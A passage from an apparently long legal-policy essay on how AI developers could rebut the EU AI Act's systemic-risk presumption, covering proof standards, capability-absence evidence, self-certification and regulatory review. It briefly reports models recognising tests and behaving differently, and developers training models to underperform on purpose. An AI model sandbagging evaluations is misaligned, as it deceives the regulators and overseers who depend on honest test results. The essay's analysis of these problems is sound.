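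If the Commission applies the test that way, the presumption would work rather like a strict version of Thayer's rule, because strong evidence would end it. The Commission could then reverse its acceptance if the facts changed substantially or the developer's information proved substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Otherwise it could classify the model as posing systemic risk only by designating it under Article 52(4), on the separate criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission could also prevent strong evidence alone from ending the presumption by reading "manifestly calling into question" to mean "proving wrong", which is close to what ByteDance accused it of doing.

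The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding but will guide enforcement, and only the Court of Justice can interpret Article 52 authoritatively. The ByteDance appeal therefore matters to AI developers. If the Court requires less than the General Court did for a company to call a presumption into question "manifestly", developers will invoke that ruling, because the Commission chose the same word.

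### Is the European presumption irrebuttable in practice?

There is a reasonable argument that the standard for rebuttal is too high. A developer that admits high-impact capabilities has to disprove a very broad kind of risk using features of the model itself, without relying on its safeguards, while one that denies having them depends on guidelines that a court could set aside. In both cases, rebuttals are meant to succeed only exceptionally, promising but incomplete evidence doesn't lead to an investigation, and the developer has to comply with the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. Some developers will reasonably conclude that complying is cheaper than arguing.

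The Commission adds to the problem because it intends to consider the amount of compute a second time, when it weighs the rebuttal. The developer is trying to show that compute is a poor guide to its model, and the Commission will count that same compute against it. That may be fair for a model whose compute is a hundred times the threshold. But if the Commission gave compute decisive weight for every model, the basic fact would defeat every rebuttal.

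Paragraph 50 of the ByteDance judgment offers the best legal answer. The judges refused to treat the preamble's list of relevant evidence as the threshold itself, because the legislature had made the presumption rebuttable. The AI Act also uses the word "presumed" and gives the company a right to answer. A developer could argue by analogy that Article 52 can't be read to mean that nobody can ever deny high-impact capabilities, or that compute always outweighs test results. The analogy is imperfect because the two Acts differ in wording and purpose, but it gives the Court of Justice a good reason to endorse the Commission's capability route.

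The developer of a model that has fallen well behind the leaders should be able to rebut the presumption even under a demanding standard, because the gap will be large and will appear on many tests. The Commission recognised an easy case under nearly the same wording when it accepted Samsung's rebuttal for its browser. Still, the effort may not be worth it if the duties are light.

A model close to the leaders, by contrast, will have mixed results, better on some tests and worse on others. Mixed results seldom call anything into question *manifestly*, so the model's developer will nearly always lose. The legislators would presumably accept this, since they wanted to regulate such models and a mistaken exemption could do serious harm.

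The risk route is almost closed to models that do match the leaders. The best candidate might be a model whose developer left all biology, chemistry and computer code out of the training data, so that it writes and reasons as well as any other but lacks any information that would help an attacker. The developer would call that a specific characteristic, but the Commission could call it a mitigation, and the guidelines do not define the boundary between the two. A drafter who wants the risk route to be usable should define that boundary in the text, for example by allowing arguments based on what a model never learned and excluding those based on trained refusals.

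## Gathering evidence that a model lacks a capability

Whichever standard applies, a developer that wants to rebut the presumption must show that its model lacks a capability, which is harder than showing that it has one. If a tester asks a model to break into a practice network and the model succeeds, it has the ability, unless the test was scored wrongly or the model had memorised the solution in training. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have prompted it badly, withheld a tool it needed or stopped too soon.

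*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission, accidentally shows how a capable model can get a low score. It ranked 33 models by their scores on four benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known reasoning models of its day, came 31st, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, came fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens, the units of text a model may use, before it gave an answer. On one multiple-choice science test it scored 7%, though random guessing would have scored about 25%. A score that far below chance is a clear sign of a fault, but a milder fault would have produced a low score that looked believable.

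Even a sound test can miss what a model knows. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The best two met about 41% of the grading criteria, yet one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge. A developer could truthfully submit the 41% score as evidence that a model lacks a capability and leave out the results with hints. The paper is a company's own preprint, and each agent attempted each task only once, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

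### Counting failures

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. The highest success rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A model that succeeds about once in seven attempts would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. For 300 failures in a row to be equally likely, the model's success rate would have to be about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same rates, so a developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row to get down to 0.1%.

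A standard of proof concerns how probable it is that the model lacks the capability, which a 95% confidence limit does not measure. Calculating that probability from the test results requires some assumption about the model before testing. The last two columns below assume that the decision-maker initially treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate (95% confidence) | Probability that the true rate is below 5% | Probability that it is below 1% |
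|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 66% | 19% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% | 64% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Twenty failures would satisfy a preponderance standard if "lacks the capability" means succeeding less than 5% of the time, but not if it means less than 1%. A statute that sets the standard of proof without defining the capability this precisely leaves open much of how hard rebuttal will be. A decision-maker who already suspects that the model has the capability because of its training compute will also want more failures than the table shows.

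The calculation also assumes that every attempt adds new information. If the 300 attempts were 15 tries at each of 20 tasks, and the model did much the same thing on every try at a given task, the developer has little more than 20 results and the figure is again near 14%.

The figure limits the success rate only under the conditions of the test, and uncertainty about other conditions is usually more important. Three hundred attempts with a clumsy prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt. A customer may write a better one, connect the model to a search engine or a laboratory database, or fine-tune it on the task if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Repeating the old test does not reduce this uncertainty, so after the first few hundred failures a developer should probably spend its money on testing under different conditions.

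### What a developer can file

A developer has four main kinds of evidence to choose from, and they differ in cost as well as in strength.

| Evidence | What it can show | Burden it could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | That the model trails other models, or lacks knowledge that a dangerous task requires | Production; persuasion if the gap is large and appears on many tests |
| Expert tests with serious effort to draw out the capability | That skilled people could not get the model to do the task | Production; persuasion on a preponderance, and perhaps more if the attempts are numerous and varied |
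| Human trials | That people with the model did no better than people without it | Production; persuasion only if the trial is large enough to exclude the amount of help that matters |
| Outside evaluations | Any of the above, from testers with less stake in the result | Persuasion, including clear and convincing evidence if the testers had full access |

None of them could rule a danger out completely.

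Benchmarks are cheap to run, and most developers already run them. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission to the Commission, calls capability tests the best measure of a model but concedes that benchmarks soon become too easy, go out of date and lack common standards. A low score is most persuasive when the test is easy. If a model can't answer undergraduate questions about cell biology, it probably can't guide anyone through advanced laboratory work, but a model that fails a very hard test could still have a lot of dangerous knowledge.

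Developers of the strongest models are losing that kind of reassurance. Companies could once point to biology benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts, according to a co-author of the laboratory trial described below, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. By early 2025, one OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A developer can no longer use such scores to show that its model is safe, although they don't prove that the model is dangerous.

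Expert testers should try several phrasings, supply worked examples and tools, allow plenty of time, and fine-tune the model on similar tasks to see whether a little training brings out the capability. They should also test a version without safeguards. If a model refuses all 300 requests, the refusals show only that the developer trained it to refuse, not that it lacks the capability. The Commission's guidelines also disregard mitigations when a developer argues that its model poses no systemic risk.

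### A real inconclusive record

Human trials come closest to testing whether a model would help a person do harm, which is what worries legislators. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 people also had the leading mid-2025 large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

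Over eight weeks, the participants worked independently on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed them.

Taken alone, that result suggests the models didn't help, but the numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

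After seeing this, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results suggest a positive trend, though not a statistically significant one.

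Suppose the developer of one of those models submits the trial as evidence to rebut a presumption that its model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work. The developer easily meets a burden of production, because a reasonable person could conclude from the main result that the model gave no real help. Whether the developer meets a burden of persuasion depends on how much help the law presumes. The table compares a presumption that the model gives novices some help with a presumption that it at least doubles their success.

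| | Some help | At least double the success |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model lacks this capability | About 15% | About 87% |
| Some evidence (production) | Met | Met |
| Serious doubt | Arguable | Met |
| High degree of plausibility | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Preponderance | Not met | Met, if the tribunal trusts the later estimate |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Not met | Doubtful |
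| Ruling the danger out | Not met | Not met |

The 15% follows from the probability Hong and colleagues reported. The 87% is a rough calculation from their interval, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers chose the analysis behind the 87% figure after seeing how few people had finished, so the figure is weaker support for a finding by clear and convincing evidence than it might look. The participants were also inexperienced users. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to the model. The researchers caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

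A tribunal that distrusts the later estimate is left with the main result, which is compatible with AI cutting success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. It might well find the evidence evenly balanced, in which case the developer would win under Thayer's rule and lose under Morgan's. Justice Barrett expected such ties to be rare, but this one could arise even after a careful trial that took a team of four a year and, according to METR, cost $1.9 million.

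### How the record ages

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND published a second analysis of one of the tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, draws on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In the AI group, 60 people had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several alternatives, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt. Four more chose the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Of those, 12 did.

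The models had often given bad advice at this stage, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is much weaker evidence about a newer model that gives better advice if participants failed because of bad advice than if most failed because they lacked laboratory practice. A developer that filed the 2025 trial in defence of a 2026 model might not even meet the burden of production.

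Newer trials have not settled the matter. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, though on one of the tests they did no better than novices without it. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. A developer could therefore file an accurate laboratory trial as evidence that its model lacks a capability, and the regulator could answer with an equally accurate computer-based trial.

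*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon's tests of one of its own unreleased models. In the tests, 527 participants wrote hypothetical plans in four areas of weapons misuse (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), with or without the model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used it. The researchers decided beforehand to count a benefit only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to improve an existing plan. The model met these criteria in one of the four areas. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the tests, and the model no longer met the criteria.

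Fixing the criteria in advance is good practice, but these criteria treat help as absent until the data prove that it is present, so they suit a rule under which the regulator bears the burden of persuasion. A developer that bears the burden should instead state in advance the largest amount of help that would be tolerable, then show that the whole interval lies below it. Drug companies do something similar when they have to show that a new medicine is not much worse than an old one. By this test, the later estimate by Hong and colleagues excludes a tripling of success, since the interval stops at 2.62, but it doesn't exclude a doubling.

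Human trials are also slow, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. The co-author writing for METR proposes running trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using them to check the faster benchmarks. A statute could let a developer rely on such a shared trial of an earlier model if the developer also shows that its new model is no more capable than the one in the trial.

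### Comparing a model with the most advanced ones

None of these trials shows whether a model matches the leading models, which is the question under the AI Act's presumption. That is easier in one respect than finding out everything a model can do, because testers comparing two models only have to try equally hard with both, rather than draw out each one's best performance.

Hobbhahn and colleagues set out a way of making the comparison, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre:

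1. Choose a varied set of benchmarks. They suggest six, covering general knowledge, difficult science, mathematics, programming and machine learning.
2. Run them on many models, weak and strong, and put the scores on a common scale.
3. Use *principal component analysis*, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best captures how the models differ. Each model then gets one overall score.
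4. Choose a reference model on the borderline. Any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

The method works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a demonstration with four benchmarks, a single overall score accounted for 69% of the variation among the 33 models. To calculate it, Hobbhahn and colleagues multiply each benchmark result, written as a fraction, by a weight, then add the four products and subtract 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond (difficult science), 2.60 for MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), 2.30 for MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and 1.98 for HumanEval (short programming tasks).

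For illustration, the researchers took OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which put the threshold at 0.99.

Suppose the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP gets 70%, 45%, 50% and 85% on the four tests. Its score is 0.87, which is below the threshold, so its developer has a reasonable rebuttal. If the regulator then finds a better way to ask the science questions and the model gets 50% on them, its score rises to 1.04 and it is back in the regulated class. The researchers found that their ranking changed little when they added random errors or dropped a benchmark. This suggests the table is reliable as a whole, but it won't help a developer whose model is near the threshold.

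To save money, they also suggest testing in stages and removing a model from the regulated class as soon as it scores low enough. With their illustrative figures, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50% in their broken run, so it would have left the regulated class at the first stage. A regulator that adopts this shortcut should at least check whether the model finished its answers.

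The researchers call their demonstration a proof of concept and leave open whether the method is suitable for legal classification. The method measures general ability, so a model with a middling score might still be very good at one dangerous task. This limit matters less under the AI Act than under a law that presumes a particular danger.

### "Most advanced" keeps moving

A good result under this method soon goes out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the reference model and the instructions every six months. They chose GPT-4o as the reference with February 2025 in mind, and by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Nine of their 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two score at least as high as o1-preview, an early version of o1.

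Delay helps a developer that denies *high-impact capabilities*, because its model stays the same while the leading models improve. A rebuttal that failed in February might succeed in July. A developer that denies a particular *dangerous* capability is worse off waiting, because users find better prompts and build better tools. In both cases, the rule should set the date at which the decision-maker assesses the model and let the developer file again when the comparison has changed.

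Old benchmarks also cause trouble. Once the leading models and an ordinary model all score 97%, the test can no longer show that the ordinary model is behind. The researchers thought HumanEval might already have reached that point among frontier models by May 2025. Under Morgan's rule, this hurts the developer, who has to prove a gap that the test can't detect.

### Results that the developer leaves out

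A developer can file only accurate results and still mislead by leaving others out. The developer of a strong model could run 20 benchmarks, find that the model matches the leaders on 16, and file only the other four. It could cite the 5.2% and 6.6% from the laboratory trial and omit the 21 intermediate steps on which people with AI did better. It could report the three areas in which Amazon's criteria showed no benefit and omit the fourth. It could also keep running tests until the model did badly on one by chance, then file that result.

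A decision-maker can't judge a low score without knowing how many other tests the developer ran, and developers' public reports often don't help. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that no model report met a full set of reporting standards for chemical and biological tests.

A developer might also deliberately make its model score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish training a model to underperform from testing it half-heartedly. They take reassurance mainly from the damage low scores do to a developer's reputation with customers. That damage deters a developer only if it gives the regulator and its customers the same scores, so a regulator should compare the developer's filing with its advertising. Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommend that if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claimed to use, the regulator's result should prevail.

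The model, as well as the developer, may distort test results. Researchers have reported that some recent models can recognise when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. Nobody yet knows how common this is or how much it affects scores. But if a model holds back whenever a task looks like a test, 300 failures are weak evidence of what it will do for a customer, and repeating the test won't reveal the problem. Testers can make the tasks look more like ordinary work, or fine-tune the model on a few examples and see whether its performance jumps.

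### Who should bear the burden when absence is hard to prove

Selective reporting best illustrates Morgan's argument that the party with the evidence should bear the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. When that party has to persuade, any gap it leaves in the evidence counts against it.

The usual reply is that the developer can't produce proof that doesn't exist. Before the summer of 2025, no AI company had an answer to the question Hong and colleagues asked, and their trial didn't settle it either. If nobody can prove that a capability is absent, the presumption can't be rebutted in practice. The regulator has the easier task because it needs only one convincing demonstration of the capability. On this view, the law should place the burden on the regulator, which has some chance of meeting it.

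This objection is a good one against a statute that makes the developer prove that its model *cannot* do something under any circumstances, but it is much weaker against one that requires less. A developer can prove that its model failed 300 varied attempts, or that it trails the leaders on most of 20 benchmarks. The regulator's task is also easy only if it has access to the model, enough staff, and the luck to look in the right place. If it searches badly, it will find nothing, whether or not the model is dangerous.

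The developer should therefore have to prove the things it controls: what it tested, how hard it tried and whether it filed everything. The legislature can then decide what follows from them. For a particular dangerous capability, the clause might read:

> The developer proves that a model lacks a listed capability by proving that:
>
> (a) it ran the tests in the schedule on a version of the model without safeguards, using the prompts, tools and fine-tuning that the schedule requires;
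>
> (b) it has filed the result of every test of that capability, including abandoned tests; and
>
> (c) the results show, at 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is below the limit in the schedule.

With a limit of 1%, paragraph (c) requires at least 299 independent attempts without a success. A single success in 300 raises the highest success rate compatible with the results to about 1.6%, so the developer would have to continue testing or accept the duties. The schedule will need frequent updates as people find better ways to use models, and a developer that meets it may still be wrong about its model. But both sides will know before the tests begin what the developer has to prove.

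## Choosing who decides: the developer, a regulator or a court

The clause just drafted sets out what a developer has to prove but not who has to be convinced. If the developer of the 3 × 10^25 model may decide for itself whether its tests meet the schedule, compliance with the 95% confidence limit depends on its good faith. If a regulator decides, a lot depends on whether the developer has to comply while it waits for the decision. If a court decides, it can rule only after somebody sues.

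### The developer decides

Under self-certification, the developer collects the evidence, concludes that it has rebutted the presumption, and carries on as if the duties did not apply. An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, allowed this, and Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act allows it for some high-risk systems.

When a developer decides for itself whether it is exempt, the exemption starts as soon as the developer claims it. Nobody outside the company sees the evidence unless the law requires the company to file it. The exemption continues unless the regulator objects, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the claim. The claim is reviewed only if an official, a journalist or an injured person learns of it later.

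A demanding standard of proof does little when the developer judges its own evidence, because it mostly affects developers who would have been careful anyway. Suppose the statute requires clear and convincing evidence that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the developer's staff think there is a 60% chance that it lacks them. A careful developer will admit that 60% is not enough and comply, but one that is hopeful or close to a release date will find the evidence clear and convincing.

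Self-certification can also turn the burden of persuasion around without anyone intending it. By the time a regulator challenges the exemption, it is the party asking for an order or a fine, so under *Greenwich Collieries* a federal agency would normally have to prove its case. The statute may have told the developer to prove that its model is weak, but the regulator ends up proving that it is strong. One sentence prevents this:

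> In any proceeding about this exemption, the developer must prove that it was entitled to the exemption when it claimed it.

Self-certification is quick and cheap, and the developer knows its model better than anyone. A regulator with a small staff can't examine hundreds of models. Most of them are far less capable than the leading models, and making their developers wait for approval would achieve very little. Self-certification suits cases where the evidence is easy to check afterwards and a mistake does limited harm. It is a poor fit for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

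### Penalties for a false claim

A fine deters a false claim only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is larger than what the claim saves the developer. If an exemption saves a developer €20 million and the regulator catches one false claim in ten, the fine has to exceed €200 million.

Few laws set fines that high. The AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which comes to €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. If a self-certification law borrowed that cap, it would deter this company only if the regulator caught more than two-thirds of false claims. Increasing the chance of detection is usually easier than multiplying the fine, and requiring developers to file the evidence before release achieves most of that increase.

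The drafter also has to choose what to punish. Cancelling the exemption from its first day is fair, but it costs the developer only what it should have spent already. A large fine for every wrong claim, even an honest one, would deter developers of weak models from claiming the exemption, which exists for them. A fine only for bad faith avoids that problem, but the regulator then has to prove what people inside the company believed, using documents that the company holds.

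The most practical offence to target is a developer's failure to keep and file every test result, because a regulator can prove it by finding one missing result. American law already requires the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly signing a false certificate. An AI statute could require developers' chief executives to certify the list of tests in the same way.

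### Food ingredients: self-certification since 1958

The United States has allowed self-certification of food ingredients for nearly seventy years. A company that wants to use a new additive normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but when Congress set up this system in 1958, it exempted substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026) explains that manufacturers have since been able to decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA.

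The standard requires qualified experts to generally recognise the ingredient as safe, so real disagreement among them should rule it out. But the company can rely on a scientific panel's conclusion to "self-affirm" that its ingredient qualifies, as Grocery Dive describes. Some companies choose instead to ask the FDA to look at the evidence.

Nobody can properly count the ingredients that have entered the food supply without notice to the FDA, because notice is voluntary. The FDA can count the notices it receives, but these come only from companies that chose to notify it, so nobody can use them to work out an error rate. A self-certified exit for AI models would have the same flaw if developers did not have to report using it. Even after ten years, the legislature could not tell how many companies had used it.

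Critics mainly object to this secrecy. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA in March 2025 to explore ending self-affirmation, arguing that companies could introduce ingredients without notifying the agency or the public, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). In November 2025 a senator introduced the Better Food Disclosure Act, which would amend the law on these substances, according to National Law Review.

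Defenders of the system can answer that most new ingredients resemble old ones, that requiring full approval for each would overwhelm the FDA, and that selling an ingredient that doesn't qualify is illegal whether or not the company has filed anything. The last point is correct, but the FDA can't act until it learns about the ingredient.

The FDA's proposed rule of August 2026 is milder than Kennedy's instruction. It would require companies to notify the agency whenever they conclude that an ingredient is generally recognised as safe, but it would not require premarket approval (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, *From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). Companies could keep selling an ingredient before they file and while the FDA reviews the notice (Arnall Golden Gregory, *Self-GRAS No More*, 2026). The company would still decide first, and its product could stay on sale if the FDA did not respond,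 but the agency would know about the claim and its basis.

For substances already on sale, a company could file a simpler "streamlined submission", which Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) describes as essentially a notice of what the substance is and how companies use it. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* (2026), the rule would take effect 60 days after publication in final form, companies would have another 18 months to comply, and the streamlined route would stay open for one year.

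None of this is law yet, and the comment period runs to 9 December 2026. In *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026), Kelley Drye expects debate about whether the FDA has the legal authority to demand notices and the capacity to handle them. A legislature writing an AI statute can avoid both arguments by including the duty to file from the start and funding staff to read the filings. Adding the duty decades later would mean sorting out everything that companies have already put on sale.

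### Company safety frameworks

AI companies also certify their own models privately, and in this version the developer both writes the test and judges the result. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set out which capabilities would require which safeguards. Its highest level for computer security is "Critical", which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

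On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

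OpenAI in effect placed the burden of persuasion on anyone claiming that the model lacked the capability. When its staff could not tell whether the model had it, they treated the model as if it did. This is Morgan's rule with a very high standard of proof, on its face the strictest in the earlier list.

The standard can't be quite that strict in practice, because OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the level below Critical even though no test can fully exclude a capability. At some point, its staff must treat the remaining doubt as too small to matter. OpenAI did not specify that point in its announcement, and a company that applies its own standard never has to specify it.

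By 1 September the doubt had gone, and OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

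OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and told the public why. This is fair evidence that a company can reach an unwelcome conclusion about its own product.

After finding that the model had the capability, OpenAI also decided, in its own favour and in the same document, whether its safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also described further layers of protection, including monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, which may well catch most of the remaining 8.5%. An independent regulator might have accepted these protections or asked for another month of tests, but nobody had the power to ask for more. The company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement (OpenAI, *Safety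 overview*, 2026).

A legislature could borrow the phrase "cannot rule out" as a trigger for outside review. If the phrase triggers only the developer's own review, it makes the company more cautious but gives no one outside it a right to disagree.

### The European Commission decides

Under the AI Act, the developer files its arguments and the European Commission accepts or rejects them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training has finished or even begun. Article 52 lets the developer present its arguments "with its notification", so it may have to rebut the presumption before there is a model to test. Under its guidelines, the Commission therefore accepts forecasts, such as benchmark scores predicted from smaller models.

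A forecast is a poor substitute for the evidence described in the previous section, but a developer can't run 300 varied attempts on a model that doesn't exist yet. If it waits for real results, it may miss its chance under the Act to present them.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision and lets it see the file and respond. It gives reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the Commission could not remove them by rewriting its guidelines. The public sees much less, because Article 52 requires a published list of models with systemic risk but not publication of the evidence or the reasons. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether a filing leaves out an obvious test.

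#### While the rebuttal is pending

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the developer's duties, which apply from the time its model meets the legal condition. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the duties continue. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the developer learns of the decision. A developer with a plainly weak model must therefore bear the compliance costs for the whole waiting period and cannot recover them when it wins.

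Article 52 also sets no deadline for the decision and gives the Commission's silence no legal effect, so in practice silence works as a rejection. By contrast, the Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a gatekeeper after receiving complete information. An AI developer would have to rely on the EU treaties, which allow a company to formally call on the Commission to act and to sue if it has not taken a position within two months.

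This arrangement is safe where the model turns out to be dangerous, but it leaves the Commission with little reason to hurry. A fairer clause keeps the duties in place and adds a clock:

> The duties continue until the regulator accepts the rebuttal. The regulator shall decide within 90 days of receiving a complete filing. If it does not, the developer may ask the court to decide in its place.

Article 52(5) allows a developer to request reassessment six months after the Commission has *designated* its model under Article 52(4). It doesn't mention developers who failed to rebut the presumption after their models crossed the compute threshold, although these models fall behind the leaders just as quickly. A drafter should give both groups the same right.

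#### How closely EU courts look

A developer can challenge a rejection in the General Court, normally within two months. The judges decide for themselves what the law means, including what a developer must do to call a presumption "manifestly" into question. But when a decision depends on a complex technical assessment, EU courts usually look for a manifest error and don't substitute their own view of the science.

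Judges still have a fair amount to check. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission refused because it thought a European instrument had equivalent scientific value. The Court of Justice annulled the decision, partly because the experts the Commission had consulted lacked the necessary technical knowledge. It held that the wider the Commission's discretion, the more it matters that officials examine the evidence carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court added that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion.

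The microscope case closely resembles an AI rebuttal because the officials had to compare the capabilities of two machines. A developer would have a good chance of succeeding if the Commission had relied on a broken benchmark, such as the run in which DeepSeek-R1 never finished its answers, but a poor chance if it argued only that the Commission should have given more weight to mathematics than to programming.

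Judicial review therefore adds a second tie-break in the Commission's favour. If the judges can't tell whether the model has high-impact capabilities but find the Commission's reasoning sound, the rejection stands. Suing doesn't suspend the duties unless the court orders a suspension. ByteDance asked for such an order in its own case and did not get one.

### The pesticide presumption of 1975

The Commission has little experience deciding rebuttals about AI models, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied a rebuttable presumption of danger to pesticides for ten years. American law forbids the sale of a pesticide that the EPA has not registered, and the EPA may register one only if it poses no unreasonable risk, taking its benefits into account. In 1972 Congress gave the agency until October 1976 to re-examine the tens of thousands of products already on sale.

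In late 1975, the EPA responded with the "rebuttable presumption against registration". National Academies' *FIFRA and the RPAR Process* describes how it worked in 1979. Each of these findings would trigger the presumption:

- The pesticide was acutely poisonous, by a set formula, to people, domestic animals or wildlife.
- It caused tumours, mutations or other long-term harm in people or test animals, or threatened to reduce wildlife populations or kill endangered species.
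- No antidote or emergency treatment existed for someone poisoned by a single exposure.

The manufacturer then had 45 days to reply, and could ask for 60 more. It could rebut the presumption by showing that the EPA was wrong to find the trigger met, that the manufacturer could reduce the risk until significant harm was unlikely, or that the benefits outweighed the risk. The AI Act has no equivalent of the last ground, so a developer can't rebut its presumption by proving that the model is useful.

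The EPA needed valid evidence that a trigger had been met, and the manufacturer then had to persuade the agency. This division came largely from the courts. In a 1971 case about DDT, the federal appeals court in Washington held that once someone raised a substantial question about a pesticide's safety, the manufacturer had to justify keeping it on the market. Later courts called this burden heavy.

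#### What happened to the cases

The EPA planned to finish each case in about 300 days. By mid-1979, it had started fewer than 30 and completed seven. *Pesticide Safety Regulation under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act* (Gasior, 1989), a student note very critical of the agency, reports that the EPA had identified 68 candidates by 1984. It had begun proceedings on 36 of them, all before 1981, and started none between April 1981 and March 1984. Ten of the 36 were still unfinished in June 1984.

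Congress's audit office counted 32 completed reviews since the program began (GAO 1986). The EPA had cancelled every use of about half a dozen active ingredients, cancelled or restricted some uses of 26, and taken no action on one. So when the EPA reached a decision, the manufacturer almost never kept its registration unchanged. Most reviews took between two and six years. The review of the fungicide benomyl took 58 months and ended with a label instruction that workers wear a mask while mixing it.

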